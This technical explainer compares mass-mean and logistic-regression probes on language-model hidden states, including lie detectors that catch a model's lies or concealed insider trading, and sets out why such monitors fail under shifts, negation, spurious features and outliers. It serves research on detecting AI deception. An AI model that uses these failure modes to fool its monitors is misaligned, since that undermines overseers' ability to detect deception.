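### Which predictions have researchers checked?

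Belrose's theorems predict that edits along the mean difference will be the safest, but they need the extra assumption to predict anything about transfer. Experiments can test the predictions of the other two explanations.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Edits along the mass-mean direction change answers more | Mostly confirmed, but the edits differed in length |
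| Causal | Mass-mean transfers best in the layers where its edits have the most effect | Not in the quirky models |
| Causal | Directions with more effect on the answers transfer better | Contradicted by the likely-text direction |
| Statistical | Mass-mean directions vary less between samples | Confirmed |
| Statistical | A stronger penalty helps logistic regression transfer | Mixed |
| Statistical | Mass-mean's advantage after a shift shrinks as the source grows | No direct test |
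| Statistical | Random labelling errors harm logistic regression more | No direct test |

The last prediction follows from how label errors affect averages. If a random tenth of the labels in a balanced dataset are wrong, then on average the mean difference becomes 20% shorter but keeps its direction. A weakly penalised logistic probe with more dimensions than examples can change direction to fit each wrong label.

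To help separate the causal and statistical explanations, researchers could fit both probes to increasingly large samples from the same source, test each pair on the same target, and measure the effects of equal-length edits along each probe's direction. If sampling error is the cause, mass-mean's advantage should disappear as the samples grow. If the model's use of the mean-difference direction is the cause, the advantage should remain and be largest where mass-mean edits have the most effect relative to logistic ones.

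## When do mass-mean directions fail?

A mass-mean direction includes every average difference between the good and bad source examples, whatever its cause. It fails when one of those differences reverses in the target data, when no single direction can separate good from bad, or when outliers distort the averages. Logistic regression avoids some of these failures, but usually only if the source data show which features to ignore.

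### A nuisance that goes with the label

In the two-dimensional example so far, the nuisance has had the same average in both classes. Suppose instead that good responses tend to have more of it than bad ones, which shifts good responses by an average of 1.5 along (0.6, 0.8) and bad ones by −1.5. The class averages are now (1.9, 1.2) and (−1.9, −1.2), so the mass-mean direction is (1.9, 1.2), and much of it comes from the nuisance. The covariance-corrected direction is (1, −0.53), which unpenalised logistic regression would also find with unlimited data.

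In the target distribution, the link reverses, so good responses have less of the nuisance, and their mean is (0.1, −1.2). The table gives each probe's accuracy at different levels of nuisance variance within each class. The earlier examples used a variance of 4.

| Nuisance variance within a class | Mass-mean, source | Mass-mean, target | Corrected, source | Corrected, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
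| 4 | 88% | 39% | 97% | 87% |
| 1 | 98% | 30% | 99% | 66% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 21% | 100% | 36% |
| 0 | 100% | 13% | 100% | 13% |

With a variance of 4, the nuisance overlaps heavily between the classes, so it predicts the class poorly and the correction gives it little weight. As the variance falls, the nuisance predicts the class better in the source, and the correction gives it more weight. Below a variance of about 0.49, the corrected probe also does worse than chance on the target. At zero, the spread is equal in every direction and the two probes are identical. Source accuracy can't be used to detect this failure, because it approaches 100% as the target results get worse.

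Balancing the source helps, but not always enough. Reversing the link in half of the source examples cancels the nuisance out of the mean difference, which returns to (2, 0). Accuracy on the reversed target rises only from 39% to 53%, because projections onto the direction (1, 0) still contain some of the nuisance. Correcting for covariance on the balanced source raises accuracy to 94%.

For a nuisance that people can measure, such as length, balancing can be a matter of averaging within groups:

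w = ½(long good − long bad) + ½(short good − short bad).

Each term is the average hidden state of one group. Length cancels within each bracket even when the groups differ greatly in size, but all four groups need enough examples. The method cannot correct for length in the GENIES shift from short to long responses, because the better response in every source pair is the shorter one.

GENIES also has cases where the linked feature is harder to measure. In its general source data, the good response is usually helpful, correct and the kind of text a person might write. Clymer and colleagues conclude that reward models often learn to favour this persona instead of checking whether a response follows the instruction. When the target instructions ask for wrong answers, the bad response is the correct one, and mass-mean's accuracy is 11%, as we would expect if the link were reversed. When the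 instructions offer a reward for disobeying, mass-mean performs at chance.

The severity of this failure depends on the source data. LoRA's accuracy on deliberately wrong answers was 10% after training on the general data and 42% after training on programming data. One possible reason is that the general data include exam questions, which directly reward correct answers.

Text probability is another linked feature. Choosing the response with the higher probability under the model gives the right answer on 78% of source pairs in the extreme shifts and 67% in the probing ones. On target data, the LoRA reward model chose the more probable response 70% of the time and the correct one 66% of the time. But Clymer and colleagues doubt that it had simply learned to prefer probable text, because how well probability predicted the source labels was only weakly correlated (0.2) with how often probability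 and the reward model made the same mistakes on the target. They suggest that features common in the model's pretraining text may be more salient. If so, mass-mean probes are susceptible too, because they weight each feature by how far it separates the class averages, and salient features move the hidden states further.

To check whether a suspected feature is linked to the label, we can judge the source pairs by that feature alone. If choosing the longer response is right 75% of the time, length is linked to the label. We can then measure the probe's accuracy on the pairs where the better response is shorter. A large drop there suggests that the probe relies on length. This test can miss nuisance features that nobody thought to measure. Natarajan, Jain and Arora (2026) describe a probe that detected concealed insider trading surprisingly well but sometimes fired on completely honest responses.

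### A feature that reverses sign

Negation can reverse the link between a feature and the label without changing the feature. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may represent "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. This association is present in both "The city of Beijing is in China", which is true, and "The city of Beijing is not in China", which is false. Text probability shows a similar reversal in LLaMA-2-70B, where its correlation with truth is 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations.

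Let t be the direction of truth and a the direction of association. The mean difference is then

- 2(t + a) for affirmative statements, and
- 2(t − a) for negated ones.

If t and a are at right angles, the dot product of these two differences is 4(‖t‖² − ‖a‖²). This is negative when association is the stronger feature, so a probe built on affirmative statements then ranks negated ones backwards. If the features are equally strong, the two differences are at right angles.

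Marks and Tegmark saw this progression in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the directions separating true from false pointed opposite ways for statements about cities and their negations. They became orthogonal and then aligned in later layers. Model size had a similar effect. The directions separating true from false for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13B model but the same in the 70B model.

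Training on statements and their opposites works because a cancels when the two kinds are equally common. If a share s of the source is negated, the mass-mean direction is

t + (1 − 2s)a.

A few negated examples in the source data may not be enough for the probe to rank negated statements correctly. If association is twice as strong as truth, negated examples must make up more than 37.5% of the data.

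Marks and Tegmark found that adding negations to the cities training data improved transfer, but most of the gain was on negated Spanish translations, so the probes might only have learned to handle the word "not". The improvement from adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements is better evidence that opposites remove a misleading feature, because it extended to the other datasets, which look very different.

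Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this account into an explicit model of the hidden state:

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does so only when the statements are affirmative, and negation reverses the order. The model explains why a classifier trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones in the earlier paper *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Such a classifier finds a mixture of t_G and t_P.

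Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares, then tested them on held-out topics. In LLaMA3-8B, both directions were accurate on affirmative statements, but on negated statements t_G remained accurate while t_P was almost always wrong. Number comparisons separated along t_G but not t_P, so a separate truth direction for each kind of sentence would describe the data less well. t_G also transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", which were not in the training data.

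Their remedy is closely related to mass-mean. With equal numbers of true and false statements of each polarity, the least-squares estimate of the general direction t_G is exactly half the difference between the average true and average false states. Mass-mean therefore finds the general direction if the source data is balanced in this way.

Bürger and colleagues' full lie detector did about as well as logistic regression on new topics and much better on new types of statement. It also detected a model's lies in realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy. These results are encouraging for balanced averages, but the detector uses more than t_G, so they do not isolate the effect of using t_G instead of logistic weights.

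Switching to logistic regression is unlikely to help without adding opposite statements to the training data. When Bao and colleagues trained on affirmative statements and tested on negated ones, all four of their probe types succeeded on only four of six topics in Llama-3.1-8B.

For response quality, the opposites would be requests that reverse what makes an answer good, such as asking for one sentence instead of a detailed explanation. Before pooling the two kinds, researchers can build a probe on one and measure its AUROC on the other. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that a feature has reversed sign. An AUROC near 0.5 is ambiguous, because truth and association may cancel or the layer may contain no useful signal. Repeating the test across layers helps distinguish these two cases, since cancellation should give way to good transfer in later layers.

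### Judgments that need more than one direction

A probe with one direction scores every example on a single scale from bad to good, even examples that don't belong on that scale. Suppose that true statements average (1, 0), false ones average (−1, 0), and statements about facts the model hasn't learned average (0.9, 3). The mass-mean direction is (1, 0), so the third group gets an average score of 0.9, almost the same as true statements. A two-class logistic probe would have the same problem, because neither probe was trained on the third group.

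Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this in 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They also wrote statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and labelled these "neither" because a model could not have learned whether they are true.

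The mean-difference probe could abstain through conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to turn a score into a set of plausible labels that includes the right one with a chosen probability. The probe's answer counted as "neither" unless the set contained exactly one of "true" and "false". Even so, it often confidently labelled statements about invented things as true or false. These statements often had the same scores as ordinary true or false ones, so a badly placed threshold was not the only problem.

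Three-class probes did substantially better. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained three linear probes, one each to separate true, false and "neither" statements from the rest, then combined the scores into probabilities. Their method also learns which tokens carry the evidence. It transferred better between datasets than a three-class support vector machine that uses only the last token. The three-class probes had an unfair advantage over mass-mean, though, because they were trained on examples of "neither".

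The directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take as evidence that models represent truth and falsehood asymmetrically. But a third class could produce this result by itself. If the three class averages form an equilateral triangle and the spread is equal in every direction, the "true versus rest" and "false versus rest" directions are 120 degrees apart, even though a single line joins the true and false averages.

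They also found that, of the four directions they tested, the mean-difference direction had the weakest specific effect on the model's answers when added to hidden states, at 0.155 compared with 0.439 for their own probe. Marks and Tegmark, by contrast, found that mass-mean directions affect answers more than logistic ones. The tests used different models, edits and competing probes, so the contrast mainly weakens the claim that models always use the mean-difference direction.

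The third class also matters for partial text. The sentence "The city of Riga is in Latvia" is not true or false until its last word, yet Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that two-class probes gave confident labels to earlier words such as "the" and "of". A judge that averages its scores over all the tokens of a response would include many of these meaningless scores.

One way to test for this problem is to score examples that have no right answer, such as questions about invented places or pairs that human judges call a tie. Ideally, their scores fall between the two class averages, and the score differences for tied pairs are near zero. If these values are as extreme as those for ordinary examples, the probe needs another class or a separate test of whether it should judge the example.

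Even without a third class, one direction may be too few. Braun compared individual paired differences with their average and found that steering was more reliable for behaviours where the two pointed in similar directions. Low similarity can mean that the average combines unlike things, but it may also come from noise, which is large in a space with thousands of dimensions. Averaging the differences within each topic or task before making this comparison reduces the noise. If a probe built on one group then fails on another, a single direction may not work for both.

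### Counterexamples that take over the average

When a probe gives false alarms, adding similar examples with the correct label to the source data can fix the problem for logistic regression but fail for mass-mean. Levy (2024), in *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?*, built a probe for Mistral-7B from pairs of facts and lies. It detected lies well, but it also fired when the model wrote fiction, solved simple reasoning problems or wrote correct code. When the question was "Do you like dogs?", it fired on the answer "No" but not on "Yes".

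Levy paired every lie with a fact and a piece of fiction, both labelled honest, to stop the probe from flagging fiction as dishonest. The original probe used PCA on the paired differences. On the new data, neither PCA nor mass-mean separated requests for facts from requests for lies. Logistic regression separated them extremely well and no longer flagged fiction as dishonest. Logistic regression on the original data had not fixed the false alarms, so both the new data and the new method were necessary.

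Levy's explanation is that fiction differs from the lies in many superficial ways, and these large differences swamp the smaller one between facts and lies. A small example shows how. Let the first number in the hidden state separate facts from lies and the second measure literary style:

| Text | Hidden state | Mass-mean score, (1, 3) | Maximum-margin score, (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 |
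| Fiction | (−1, 6) | 17 | 3 |
| Lies | (−1, 0) | −1 | −3 |

Fiction has the same first number as lies, so the original probe fired on it. With equal amounts of fact and fiction, the average of the honest examples is (0, 3), so the mass-mean direction is (1, 3) and mostly measures style. The maximum-margin direction, which logistic regression approaches on separable data, gives facts and fiction the same score. If noise adds a variance of 0.25 in each direction, the AUROC for telling facts from lies is 0.81 with the mass-mean direction and above 0.99 with the maximum-margin direction. Mass-mean also scored above 0.99 before the fiction was added.

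The mean difference can be repaired here. Taking the difference between facts and lies, (2, 0), and removing its component along the difference between facts and fiction, (2, −6), gives (1.8, 0.6), which points in the same direction as (3, 1). This method uses only averages and needs no optimiser. *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?* proposes a similar projection for future work, which would keep facts and lies apart while bringing factual and fictional writing together. Giving fiction a tenth of the weight in the honest average would also produce the direction (3, 1) in this example, but finding the right weight would require held-out source data.

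After the change, logistic regression ignored fiction but still fired on correct reasoning and code, which are also harmless. Its response to made-up answers fell between its responses to facts and lies. The results also varied between models. A detector for Phi-3, another small model, hardly fired on fiction or code in the first place, but it missed made-up answers that the Mistral detector caught.

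Mass-mean directions can also fail when counterexamples are few. If 1% of the source pairs come from a new kind of data, they contribute only 1% of the average and barely move the direction unless their differences are unusually large. LoRA's accuracy on sycophancy rose sharply with about six such examples out of 650, and mass-mean could hardly match that without giving them extra weight.

After adding counterexamples, measuring AUROC separately on the old contrast and the new one is more informative than combining them. In the example, the mass-mean direction separates fiction from lies almost perfectly but has become much worse at separating facts from lies, which a combined AUROC would partly hide. Comparing the lengths of the two mean differences beforehand also helps, because the longer one will dominate an equal-weight average.

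### Outliers, uneven topics and moved thresholds

A class average weights every example equally, so one extreme hidden state can change the mass-mean direction. In the original two-dimensional example with 50 good responses, suppose one response's second coordinate is 100 too high, perhaps because the software read the wrong token. The good average's second coordinate rises by 2, and the mass-mean direction changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1). Accuracy on ordinary source examples falls from 78% to 64%.

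Logistic regression resists outliers only if it classifies them correctly. Its usual direction here, (1, −0.68), gives the faulty response a score of about −67, so training would give that example almost full weight. Dropping the few states furthest from their class median protects either probe better, as does using the median of each coordinate instead of its mean. Leaving out each example in turn shows which ones are influential. Removing a state from a class of n examples moves the class average by the state's distance from that average divided by n − 1. An example is worth inspecting if this shift is a sizeable fraction of the length of the mean difference.

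An uneven mix of topics can do similar damage without any extreme values. If 80% of good responses but only 20% of bad ones are about cooking, the mean difference includes 0.6 times the difference between cooking and the other topics. Balanced averaging removes it. Compute the mean difference within each topic, then average the results:

w = (1/K) Σ (μ₊ − μ₋),

where the sum runs over the K topics. Pairing responses to the same request also cancels the topic, but a topic with most of the pairs still dominates the direction. Equal weights prevent this, at the cost of more noise from topics with few examples.

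Bürger and colleagues used equal numbers of statements from each topic and centred each dataset on its own average. Marks and Tegmark balanced individual words as well. When they wrote false statements about cities, they drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. Otherwise a statement ending in "China" might have been more likely to be true, and a probe could have learned to detect the country instead of the truth. Hidden states at the last word did sometimes cluster by country, whether or not the statement was true.

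If the topic alone predicts the label better than chance, the classes contain different mixes of topics. If the ordinary and topic-balanced mass-mean directions also rank held-out examples from each topic very differently, the mix was affecting the probe.

A moved threshold is a separate problem. Recentring on the target average fixes it only when good and bad examples are equally common. Otherwise, the threshold should go at the midpoint between the two class averages, which is

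average target score + (½ − π) × gap,

where π is the share of good examples and the gap is the difference between the good and bad average scores. In the earlier example where 80% of the statements are true, the average is 0.6 and the gap is 2, so the formula gives 0.6 − 0.3 × 2 = 0, the right threshold. It needs an estimate of π, and it assumes that the gap measured on the source still holds in the target.

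Recentring also needs a batch of target examples, but GENIES allows methods to use only one at a time. The test data divides neatly into clearly good and clearly bad responses, and Clymer and colleagues wanted to prevent methods from exploiting that division, which real data would lack. The restriction does not hurt mass-mean when it ranks pairs, because ranking needs no threshold.

A few dozen labelled target examples are enough to tell whether a probe is failing because the threshold has shifted or because the direction is bad. If AUROC is high but accuracy is near chance, the probe can be kept and only the threshold needs to change. If AUROC is also near or below 0.5, changing the threshold won't help.
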